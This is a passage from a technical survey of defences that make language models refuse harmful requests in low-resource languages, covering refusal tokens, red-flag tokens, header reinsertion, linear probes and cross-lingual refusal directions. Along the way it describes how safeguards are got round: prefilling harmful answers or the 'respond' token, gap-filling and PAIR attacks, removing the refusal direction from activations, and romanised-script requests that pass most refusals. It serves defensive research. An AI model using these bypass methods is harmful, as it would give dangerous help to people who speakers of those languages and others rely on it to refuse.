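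Favouring the correct token may not produce a refusal. Qwen's Yoruba refusals begin with "Mo" ("I"), but making "Mo" more likely would help only if the model tended to continue it with a refusal. A full list of Yoruba refusal phrases from a translator wouldn't train the model to use them either.

The shortage is worse for some models than others. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, gave several models plain harmful requests in ten languages. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to 6.0% of them in English and 54.0% in Bengali, while GPT-4o's rates were 4.0% and 8.0%. The remaining replies were not all refusals, but GPT-4o would probably provide plenty of Bengali refusals to collect tokens from and Llama far fewer, so collection is easiest for the models that least need the extra protection.

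### No tests outside English

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these three methods in a language other than English. Gu and colleagues used English requests. Liu and colleagues used a benchmark that has translations into ten other languages, but ran only the English version. Yang and colleagues put Chinese and Russian entries in their lists but tested the method on English benchmarks, so the contribution of the Chinese words is unknown.

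Atil and colleagues note that researchers have evaluated most defences only in English. Their own ten-language test covers a safety prompt and a classifier that filters replies, neither of which depends on refusal tokens.

MultiJail contains 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated from English into nine languages, including Chinese, Korean and Swahili. *Soteria* (2025) used it to test a defence that adjusts language-specific parameters. Running J-Anchor on the same requests with its Chinese words, without them, and with the word-free direction would show whether the word list matters outside English. The test should also include harmless requests in the same languages, to measure over-refusal.

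## Control tokens that belong to no language

Developers have to rebuild a list of refusal words for every language and every tokenizer. A control token avoids this, because the same vocabulary entry can come before a refusal in Korean, Swahili or English. But the model still has to produce the token for harmful requests in every language.

### A label at the start of the reply

Jain and colleagues tested their "refuse" and "respond" tokens on Llama 3 8B. The training data combined ordinary conversations with about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples, which are borderline requests that deserve an answer. The refusals came from a dataset called CoCoNot, which covers both harmful requests and questions that a model can't answer properly, for example because information is missing.

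The test set had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 contrast requests. Another language model judged the replies. The F1 score in the table penalises both missed and needless refusals.

| Version | F1 | Harmful requests refused | Contrast requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control tokens | 0.918 | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| Control tokens, no threshold | 0.940 | 99.5% | 13.3% |
| Control tokens, threshold 0.1 | 0.938 | 100% | 22.8% |

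Adding the tokens to the training data helped even without a threshold. The model already refused nearly every harmful English request, so the gain came mostly from fewer needless refusals and from the categories that don't involve harm. With a threshold of 0.1, the model also refused the last few harmful requests, but it refused many more contrast requests too.

The token doesn't fully determine what follows. After "refuse", 1,019 of 1,048 replies were refusals, and after "respond", 277 of 323 were answers. When Jain and colleagues blocked the "refuse" token on XSTest, the share of unsafe requests that the model refused fell from 90.5% to 63.5%, so it still refused most of them in ordinary words. Llama-3.1-8B seldom refuses in Yoruba, so far fewer refusals would remain there if the token were missing.

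When the token does appear, the software can detect it in any language, stop the model and show a refusal that a translator wrote in advance, so the model never has to compose a Yoruba refusal itself. The software must also stop users from prefilling the "respond" token, an attack Jain and colleagues point out.

### Nearly any token can carry the signal

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of token matters little for the defence. The researchers worked with diffusion language models such as LLaDA, which fill in the blanks of a reply over several rounds. They blanked out random positions in harmful answers and trained the models to fill each one with the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks the end of a text. In safe replies, the models learned to restore the original words.

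One attack on diffusion models supplies a harmful answer with gaps for the model to fill. It succeeded 82.9% of the time on LLaDA before this training and 1.3% afterwards. Jeung and colleagues then repeated the training with three other tokens: a reserved symbol absent from the model's earlier training, the common word "the" and the rarer word "claim". In the table, PAIR is an attack that repeatedly rewords the request, MMLU tests general knowledge and MBPP tests programming.

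| Token | Gap-filling attack succeeds | PAIR succeeds | MMLU score | MBPP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of sequence | 1.3% | 12.5% | 63.2 | 38.0 |
| Reserved symbol | 3.1% | 13.8% | 60.5 | 31.4 |
| "the" | 3.1% | 15.0% | 55.7 | 31.0 |
| "claim" | 1.9% | 13.8% | 55.3 | 37.8 |

All four tokens defended about equally well, but the three alternatives to the end-of-sequence token reduced general ability more. Using "Claim" lowered the MMLU score by almost eight points and hardly lowered the programming score, while the reserved symbol gave a higher MMLU score than "Claim" but a lower programming score. Jeung and colleagues suggest that the end-of-sequence token does the least damage because models already produce it often, both at the end of a text and as padding.

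The word "the" has nothing to do with refusing, so its link to harm must come entirely from training. A Swahili word would presumably have worked too. If so, such a method would work in Swahili only as well as the training carries over to harmful Swahili text, and choosing a better token would not improve that.

Refusing with the end-of-sequence token also removes the need to write a refusal in the user's language, because the reply is empty or breaks off. The drawback is that the user gets no explanation.

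### A flag that can appear at any point

*A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) describes a token that a model learns to insert whenever harmful content appears or is about to appear. A model that labels its reply at the start, by contrast, has to choose the label before it has written anything. An extra term in the training loss for the red flag token keeps the rest of the text close to what the original model would have written. Developers can monitor the token's probability throughout the reply.

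A "refuse" token predicts whether the model will refuse, while a red flag token marks harmful content in the text. The difference could matter in a language where the model recognises harm but seldom refuses, because the red flag token could still appear in the middle of a harmful answer.

In tests on small Llama, Mistral and Phi models, the red flag caught nearly all harmful replies produced by prefilling or repeated sampling. It still worked in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, although the training examples were short single exchanges. It was less reliable against attackers who could alter the model's activations. Removing the refusal direction stopped it from working on Mistral and Phi, but not on Llama.

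The paper also reports that the red flag generalises to languages the model does not formally support, such as Japanese for Llama 3. This appears to be the only published evidence on a control token outside English. The result is encouraging, but Llama-3.1-8B refuses harmful requests far more often in Japanese than in Yoruba, so a flag that works in Japanese could still fail in Yoruba.

A red flag token is easy to count in any language because software only has to check whether it appeared. This avoids the problems with keyword lists and multilingual judges, but the count depends on the model's own classification of its output. If the model wrote harmful instructions in Swahili without producing the token, the software would count them as safe.

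### Reinserting the assistant header

Every chat model already has some control tokens. The chat format marks the start of the assistant's turn with a few fixed tokens called the assistant header. This header contains the word "assistant" in Llama 3.1 and "model" in Gemma 2. These are English words, but the software inserts the same tokens whatever language the user writes in.

Models learn to refuse immediately after this header. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that inserting it again in the middle of a harmful reply often makes the model stop and refuse. Their method reinserts the header at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, to check the reply, and it has two variants.

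In the "rethinking" variant, the software copies the text so far, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards them and the model continues the original reply.

The other variant adds the header but generates no text. It passes the model's activations at one of the header tokens to a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to classify the text as harmful or not. The probe takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the reply is.

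The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, averaged over four attacks that alter the request.

| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The method also works against long prefilled answers. When prefilled with 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma-2-9B on its own refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four benchmarks. A version with the recovery training of Qi and colleagues refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time. Rethinking raised the rate to between 79.2% and 93.6%, and the probe raised it to at least 99.7%.

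On harmless XSTest requests, rethinking raised a false alarm 6.2% of the time and the probe 0.4%. However, Yang and colleagues found that header-based defences usually raised more false alarms than J-Anchor.

Rethinking still depends on English words. In the prefilling tests, Zhang and colleagues detect refusals by matching keywords such as "I cannot", which a Korean refusal would not contain. Translating the keywords would only partly help. On Llama 3's tokenizer, 20 tokens of Khmer hold about as much text as two or three tokens of English. A Japanese refusal that gives its reason first might not reach the verb within 20 tokens.

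Rethinking also requires a model that is inclined to refuse. On Ministral, 60.0% of attacks still succeeded with it, compared with 2.0% with the probe, so the activations distinguished harmful text even where the model didn't refuse. Something similar might happen in a low-resource language, where a model could have a usable internal signal but little training in refusing.

The probe uses no refusal words, but it is trained on about 20,000 harmless conversations and 10,000 harmful ones. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful ones came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply. The same procedure produced the prefilled test answers, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise that model's style. The results in the table are better evidence because they come from answers the attacked models wrote themselves.

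Language could mislead the probe in the same way as style. If Swahili text appeared only among the harmless examples, the probe could learn to treat Swahili as a sign of harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues report no test that would reveal this.

Heavy token splitting could also delay detection. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped right after the request and separated only as the reply grew. A hundred tokens of Khmer contain about as much text as twelve tokens of English, so a check after a hundred tokens of a Khmer reply would have little text to assess. Later checks could still detect the harm, but the user would already have seen the start of the reply.

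### One threshold in two languages

Most of these methods compare a number with a threshold, and a threshold that works in English may be wrong for another language. Suppose a model gives the "refuse" token the following probabilities for five harmful and five harmless requests in each of two languages. (The numbers are invented.)

| Language | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
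| English | 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.81, 0.62 | 0.30, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Swahili | 0.41, 0.33, 0.27, 0.18, 0.06 | 0.12, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model produces the "refuse" token for all five harmful requests in English and none of the harmless ones. In Swahili, it misses all five harmful requests, even though the token's probability is mostly higher for them than for the harmless ones.

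Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch four of the five harmful Swahili requests. But if the developer lowered it for every language, the model would also refuse the harmless English request, which has a probability of 0.30. A separate threshold for Swahili would avoid this. Jain and colleagues did something similar with categories of request. They trained a separate refusal token for each category and set a threshold of 0.1 for only the two categories that the model refused least often. F1 rose from 0.935 to 0.946, while refusals of contrast requests stayed at about 12%.

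A developer could get the same result by keeping the threshold at 0.5 and adding a constant b to the token's score whenever the request is in Swahili:

b = log((1 − 0.15) / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

This multiplies the token's odds by about 5.7. Its probability rises from 0.18 to 0.55 for the harmful request, crossing the threshold, but only from 0.12 to 0.44 for the harmless one.

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a model's probabilities, would not help here. Jain and colleagues divided the scores by a temperature of 2 before applying softmax, which brought the predicted refusal rates closer to the actual ones. If "refuse" and "respond" are the only likely tokens, this moves every probability towards 0.5 but never past it. The highest Swahili probability would rise from 0.41 to about 0.45, still below the threshold.

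No threshold can separate all the harmful Swahili requests from the harmless ones, because one harmful request has a probability of 0.06 and one harmless request has 0.12. Recalibration moves the probabilities in a language up or down but keeps them in the same order. Suppose that in Yoruba the harmful requests had probabilities of 0.09, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and the harmless ones 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.025 would refuse three of each. Qwen2.5 behaved much like this in Yoruba in tests by Aziz and colleagues, refusing harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones.

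How often models fail to recognise harm in other languages is a separate empirical question, though Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues found that safety classifiers built mainly for English did worse on Japanese content.

Recalibrating for a language takes little compute. Jain and colleagues searched for thresholds by recording only which control token the model would produce for each request, without generating replies or using a judge. A developer could do the same with harmful and harmless requests in Swahili. Reading some full replies would still be worthwhile, because a "refuse" token that reliably leads to a refusal in English may not do so in Swahili. The deployed software would also have to identify the language of each request, which is difficult when the request is short or mixes languages.

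If the probabilities overlap too much, the developer has to train the model on examples in the language, which should include harmless requests. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about recent or future events, it also began refusing about 15% of ordinary trivia questions. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented this. Likewise, a model that saw Swahili only in refusals might learn to produce the "refuse" token for any request in Swahili.

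### What to rebuild for another model

Moving one of these methods to another model requires the following changes:

| Method | Tokens | Training | Settings to choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tokens | Add "refuse" and "respond" to the vocabulary | Fine-tune the model on labelled replies | Threshold |
| Red flag token | Add one token to the vocabulary | Fine-tune the model to flag harmful text | Threshold |
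| A2D | Use the model's own end-of-sequence token | Fine-tune the model on harmful and safe replies | Threshold, if the software uses one |
| Rethinking | Use the header from the model's chat format | None | Refusal keywords |
| Linear probe | Use the header from the model's chat format | Train a new probe | Header token and layer |

The benefit of adding control tokens also varies between models. When Jain and colleagues added their tokens to the training of Llama 3.1, F1 rose from 0.920 to 0.944. On a Mistral model it rose only from 0.936 to 0.939, and refusals of contrast requests increased from 12.1% to 14.5%.

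The linear probe needs no new vocabulary entry, but it depends on the model's activations, which differ even between models with the same chat format. Zhang and colleagues use the same header and header token for three sizes of Gemma 2, but read the activations at layer 9, 23 or 44 depending on the size. Fine-tuning a model changes the activations less, and after 1,000 training steps on harmless data, the original probe still stopped more than 99% of attacks with 100 prefilled tokens.

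Developers who use a closed model through an API can't read its activations, so they can't use the probe. But Zhang and colleagues applied rethinking to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by adding an assistant turn that contained only the word "assistant". The added turn raised the model's refusal rate to at least 90% at every prefill length they tested, up to 2,500 tokens. Without it, the rate fell to 15% or less at the longer lengths.

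A threshold doesn't carry over between models either, because two models can give the same Swahili request very different probabilities. A developer who recalibrates by language therefore needs a new set of thresholds for each model.

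## Whether languages share an internal refusal signal

Every token-anchored defence relies on the model processing harmful requests differently from harmless ones. If that difference is much the same in every language, a method built in English may need only small adjustments for Swahili; otherwise, developers would have to start again for each language. Researchers have tested this by taking a refusal signal from one language and measuring its effect in another. Languages share the signal to a surprising extent, but harmful requests in low-resource languages often fail to activate it, and researchers disagree about why.

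### A direction between two averages

To find the signal, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations at one layer, at the end of each request, then average each set and subtract:

refusal direction = mean activations for harmful requests − mean activations for harmless requests

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If harmful requests average (5, 3) and harmless ones average (1, 3), subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (4, 0). The second number, which might reflect the language of the requests, cancels out because it is the same in both averages. Only the first number affects a request's score. A new request with activations of (4, 7) scores 4, which is closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1.

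A direction computed from a difference between averages might have no effect on what the model does. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested this in English by changing the direction's strength while a model ran. Removing the direction made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones. The same kind of experiment can test whether two languages share a refusal signal. If changing a direction taken from English requests changes how often the model refuses in Thai, refusals in both languages depend on it.

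The name "refusal direction" is slightly misleading. The model usually refuses the harmful requests, so the difference between the averages reflects both recognising harm and refusing. Aziz and colleagues compute their direction in much the same way but call it a harmfulness direction.

### One direction in many languages

Wang and colleagues call their fourteen-language dataset PolyRefuse. For each language, they computed a direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests.

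Removing the English refusal direction sharply raised compliance with harmful requests in every language in which the model had refused reliably. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had almost the same effect, with compliance close to or above 90% in all the well-protected languages. Strengthening the English, German or Thai direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The directions were also roughly parallel to one another.

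When Wang and colleagues strengthened the English refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B, compliance fell to 0% in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Two studies that used other methods also suggest that languages share internal safety mechanisms. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that amplifying the neurons associated with safety in English reduced the frequency of harmful replies in several other languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) traces safety signals from layer to layer and identifies a small set of pathways that high-resource languages share with other languages.

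If Korean refusals depend on the same signal as English ones, J-Anchor's English and Chinese words might help in Korean too. But strengthening the direction for "sorry" in a Korean reply might only make the model switch to English. The findings apply more directly to the word-free version that Yang and colleagues tested, because its direction is also a difference between averages for harmful and harmless prompts.

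Even these directions depend partly on tokens. Wang and colleagues used their first-token refusal score both to filter the harmful requests and to choose among candidate directions, so an incomplete token set could distort the result.

### Directions from poorly protected languages

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken in Russia, and Tajik is a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic. The table shows compliance with harmful requests in each language before and after removing a direction taken from one of the four.

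| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The last two columns are hard to read because compliance was already so high that it could barely rise. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the increase by the largest increase possible:

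effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (100% − compliance before)

Removing the English direction eliminated about four fifths of the few refusals left in Bashkir, since (97.7 − 87.9) / (100 − 87.9) = 0.81. Removing the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik.

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusals in any of the four languages, but the results only partly support this. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, an effect of 0.63 by the same formula. The Bashkir direction was more erratic. Removing it lowered compliance in Bashkir itself, although removing a refusal direction should raise compliance.

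Part of the explanation may be a shortage of examples. If the procedure discards harmful requests that the model is unlikely to refuse, a model that complies with 92% of harmful Tajik requests leaves very few to average. The same shortage makes it hard to collect refusal words in Yoruba. In such a language, an English anchor may work better than one derived from the language itself. Strengthening the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, though the model remained far less safe in both than in English. In Belarusian, compliance fell to 1%, perhaps because the language is so close to Russian that the model can draw on its Russian training.

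The depth at which the signal appears also varied. Ivanova compared the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir one was almost at right angles to the English one, as unrelated directions would be. The Bashkir signal resembled the English one most at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at layers 20 to 25. J-Anchor reads its refusal signal at a few fixed layers, so it could miss a signal that peaks at other layers.

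These results come from a single model. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, which is least reliable for Bashkir.

### Missing the harm or failing to act on it

If the refusal direction works in so many languages, something else must explain why models comply so often in some of them. Wang and colleagues blame weak separation: outside English, the activations for harmful and harmless requests lie too close together. They measure this with the silhouette score, which compares distances between requests:

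s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a request's average distance from other requests of its own kind, and b is its average distance from requests of the other kind. A score near 1 means that the two groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The averages were as follows:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
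| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest silhouette score in every model, as the explanation predicts, but Yoruba does not fit. On Llama, Yoruba scores higher than German, yet the model complied far more often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that are tightly clustered but still poorly separated from harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the separation on which the explanation depends. Ivanova obtained scores that fit better: 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir, which is close to the order of the compliance rates.

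Aziz and colleagues argue that when a model fails to refuse a harmful request, it has usually still detected the harm. They sorted 23 languages into three groups by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. Averaged over three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Between the high- and low-resource groups, the rate fell from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen2.5 but only from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma.

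They then derived a single direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score requests in the others. They calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model rarely refused.

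Harmful requests in low-resource languages still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but they scored lower than harmful requests in English or German, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. A "refuse" token with a threshold chosen for English would miss harmful requests in these languages for the same reason. When Aziz and colleagues strengthened the direction, refusals in low-resource languages recovered, although they had to strengthen it more than in high-resource languages.

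The two accounts are more compatible than they look, because a language can have badly separated clusters and still have a direction that perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that harmful requests score 2 on that direction and harmless ones score 0, but that two requests of the same kind typically lie 10 units apart because their topics differ. Two requests of different kinds are then about 10.2 units apart, which gives a silhouette score of only 0.02. The AUC is still 1, because it depends only on the scores along that direction.

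A readable signal doesn't prove that the model has understood the request, though. The harmful and harmless requests in PolyRefuse come from different collections, so they also differ in topic and style. A direction could separate them based on words about weapons or hacking. Aziz and colleagues partly address this by testing their classifiers on two other benchmarks. For Gemma, the best classifier's average accuracy across harmful and harmless requests was 93% on MultiJail and 90% on IndoSafety, a benchmark for languages of Indonesia. The results for Llama were much worse, at 77% and 71%, even with one example for calibration.

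A stricter test uses pairs of requests that differ only in the harmful part. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) built 385 such pairs for *Minionese*. One pairs a request for a letter inciting violence against a group with a request for a letter encouraging peace and support. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages and trained a classifier for each language on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, which was built to be multilingual.

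For languages with at least a moderate amount of training data, including Hindi, Turkish and Swahili, the AUC was 0.85 or higher. Compliance with harmful requests was still high in some of these languages, such as Swahili, where Qwen complied 96% of the time and Aya 95%. This supports the view that the model internally represents the request as harmful but does not refuse it. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, the AUC fell almost to chance in the later layers, which suggests that those layers no longer distinguished the harmful request in each pair from the harmless one.

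This conflicts with the finding of Aziz and colleagues, whose scores remained well above chance in Yoruba. The matched pairs probably explain part of the difference. If a model can tell that a Yoruba request is about explosives but doesn't understand what the user wants to do with them, it will separate harmful from harmless requests well in PolyRefuse but fail on matched pairs. Aziz and colleagues also read the signal at different layers, in the middle of the network.

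On this evidence, each explanation is right for some languages. A better anchor could help in Swahili, where the model has a signal that it doesn't use. It would help less in Yoruba, where the model may not detect the harm that should trigger the anchor.

### Recalibrating with 32 examples of each kind

If harmful requests in low-resource languages produce the right signal at the wrong level, a developer could correct the level instead of retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues do this in three steps:

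1. **Scoring.** They compute a separate direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and score a request on all ten.
2. **Calibrating.** They train a small classifier to combine these scores into one, using requests in the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. The same examples set the threshold above which a request counts as harmful.
3. **Steering.** When the classifier labels a request harmful, the software strengthens the shared harmfulness direction while the model writes. When it labels the request harmless, the software suppresses the direction to prevent a needless refusal.

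They judge the result by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. The table shows the average over six low-resource languages: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

| Model | No steering | High-resource examples only | With 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
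| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the 32 examples of each kind, models steered by the new method refused on average 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 54.5. CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier steering methods, scored 33.6 and 6.8 with the same examples. The unsteered models averaged 34.0, so CAST made almost no overall difference and AdaSteer lowered selectivity considerably, mainly by making the models refuse harmless requests. The new method added at most about 2% to generation time and left general knowledge scores almost unchanged.

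Unlike the other models, Llama does not have a ready-made scale shared across languages. Calibrating the method only on high-resource languages made Llama less selective than it was with no steering. Calibration also transferred better between low-resource languages on Gemma than on Llama. On Gemma, a classifier calibrated in a different low-resource language did nearly as well as one calibrated in the target language, with F1 scores of 0.908 and 0.912. On Llama, calibrating in a different low-resource language lowered the score from 0.804 to 0.628.

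Recalibration also left many harmful requests unrefused, for reasons that varied by model. On Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 93.7% of the remaining failures harmless. On Qwen, it had correctly flagged 67.8% of the remaining failures, but the model complied even with the direction strengthened. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two causes. The disagreement over whether models miss harm or detect it but fail to refuse may therefore have a different answer for each model as well as for each language.

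The results were more limited in Yoruba. Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 43.5% to 87.2%, but it also refused 48.6% of harmless ones. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests rose only from 20.8% to 32.7%. All of these rates are based on judgments by GPT-4o-mini, which tends to overcount refusals.

A developer could borrow the calibration step for a token anchor. The same 64 requests could set a Swahili threshold for a "refuse" token, or for the score that determines whether J-Anchor acts. A translator can write these requests, so the developer doesn't have to collect the model's own refusals. But the method determines only whether to push the model towards refusing. As Aziz and colleagues point out, it doesn't guarantee how the refusal will be worded.

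### One shared dimension or several

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification even in English. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that a range of directions spanning several dimensions can produce refusals. Ifebi and colleagues tested whether the additional dimensions carry over to other languages by fitting five directions to each model and measuring how far apart harmful and harmless requests lay along each one.

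Only the first direction separated requests well across languages. On Qwen, its average gap was 9.7 in English and 5.3 in the other languages, while on Llama it was 2.8 and 0.75. Along the other four directions, the gap outside English was close to zero or negative, so strengthening them could make a model less safe in those languages. On Aya, one of these four was reversed for Japanese and Korean in particular. Even the first direction barely separated requests in the languages with the least data.

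J-Anchor can also keep several refusal axes. It derives them from words instead of requests, so they may not behave like the five directions here. If they do behave similarly, the additional axes could be useless or harmful in Korean, and a version that kept only the strongest axis might transfer better.

The shared direction may also cover only one kind of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) includes cases in which a model refuses because it was instructed to refuse every request, even harmless ones. Even five dimensions did not capture refusal across such varied situations. The multilingual experiments all use harmful requests, so they don't show whether languages share a signal for declining a question the model can't answer, which Jain and colleagues' "refuse" token also covers.

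### Four African languages

The strongest evidence against a shared signal comes from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), which compares English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote a second version of each that fitted local culture and usage.

For each language, the researchers computed a direction r_L between harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of the English direction r_E it retained:

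retained share = (r_E · r_L) / (r_E · r_E)

The dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. If the English direction were (4, 0) and the Hausa one (1, 3), the share would be 4/16, or 25%. A negative share means that harmful requests lie on the side where harmless English ones would be. These are the shares for the literal translations at layer 16:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
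|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili on Llama retains a substantial part of the English signal. The culturally adapted questions gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main cause of the loss in the other cases.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who could detect harm in Swahili and Amharic on both Llama and Qwen. If the Swahili share on Qwen were really negative, harmful requests would score below harmless ones on average. The choice of layer may explain some of the conflict. Oppong and colleagues report these figures at the same layer for every model, while Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where the direction most affected refusals. The questions also differed, and a direction averaged over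 ten languages probably contains less that is specific to English.

Tokenization is another possible cause. Oppong and colleagues warn that splitting text into many tokens, especially in Amharic, probably distorts the activations before any safety signal can form. Some models copied the Amharic question or produced corrupted script instead of an answer, which no change to a refusal anchor would fix. In Swahili, however, Mistral wrote a fluent and harmful answer to one question, so it evidently interpreted the request correctly.

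The study also measured how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili counterpart "Samahani". The average probability was about 1%, and about 0.2% for Swahili. This measure misses refusals worded differently, so it does not support Oppong and colleagues' conclusion that the models fail to begin a refusal in more than 98% of cases. When Aziz and colleagues had a judge read whole replies to a different set of harmful Swahili requests, Llama refused 38.6% of them and Qwen 22.9%.

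The figure is also biased against languages that need more tokens. If a model gives each token of a phrase a probability of 80%, a two-token phrase has a probability of 64% and a six-token phrase only 26%. Oppong and colleagues correct for length in a second measure, but the 1% figure comes from the uncorrected one. A defence that monitored the same phrases would miss the same cases.

A direction taken from English requests can apparently produce refusals even in a language whose harmful requests hardly activate it. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) holds a model's activations to such a direction while the model processes Yoruba, Igbo, Igala or Hausa. This made four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters safer without any examples in those languages. One of the languages, Hausa, retained almost none of the English signal in the comparison above.

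The same paper gives a rule for when this will fail. If the baseline rate, presumably of harmful replies, is below 15%, there is little left to improve, and if it is above 60%, steering makes matters worse. The upper limit doesn't hold everywhere. In Ivanova's experiment, strengthening the English direction roughly halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, where it had started at around 90%. Developers would therefore have to test each model and language, preferably with harmless requests as well.

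### Script and mixed languages

Changing the script of a request can matter as much as changing the language. Ifebi and colleagues tested each language in four forms: a machine translation, a translation that had been translated back into English and then into the language again, a version in another script, and an English request with only the harmful words in the other language. They counted every reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack.

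With ordinary translations, Llama complied with about 8% of harmful requests on average in the languages with the most data and more than 70% in the two groups with the least. Refusals dropped abruptly between the second and third groups. Llama mostly refused in 80% of the combinations of language and form in the best-resourced group, 75% in the next, and 31% in the third, which includes Hindi and Swahili.

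Writing a language in Latin letters removed much of this pattern. Llama failed to refuse 99% of harmful requests in both romanised Korean and romanised Hindi, and 97% in romanised Chinese, although it is fairly safe in ordinary written Chinese. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the change of script destroys the model's representation of the harm before it can reach the refusal signal.

The tokenizer receives completely different text when the script changes, so tokenization may well be part of the cause. Training data also contains much less Korean in Latin letters than in the Korean alphabet, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes. If the model can't decipher a romanised request, many of its replies may be confused or irrelevant. The coherence check would not catch this, because it tested a reply's language, encoding and length, not whether it answered the request.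 The 99% is therefore an upper limit on how often the model gave harmful help.

Some of the results for languages already in Latin script are odd. Qwen complied with 75% of harmful requests in ordinary Yoruba and with none in the romanized version, although romanization should change little beyond dots and tone marks. Losing those marks can make a Yoruba sentence ambiguous, but a fall to zero is suspicious, and the replies need to be checked.

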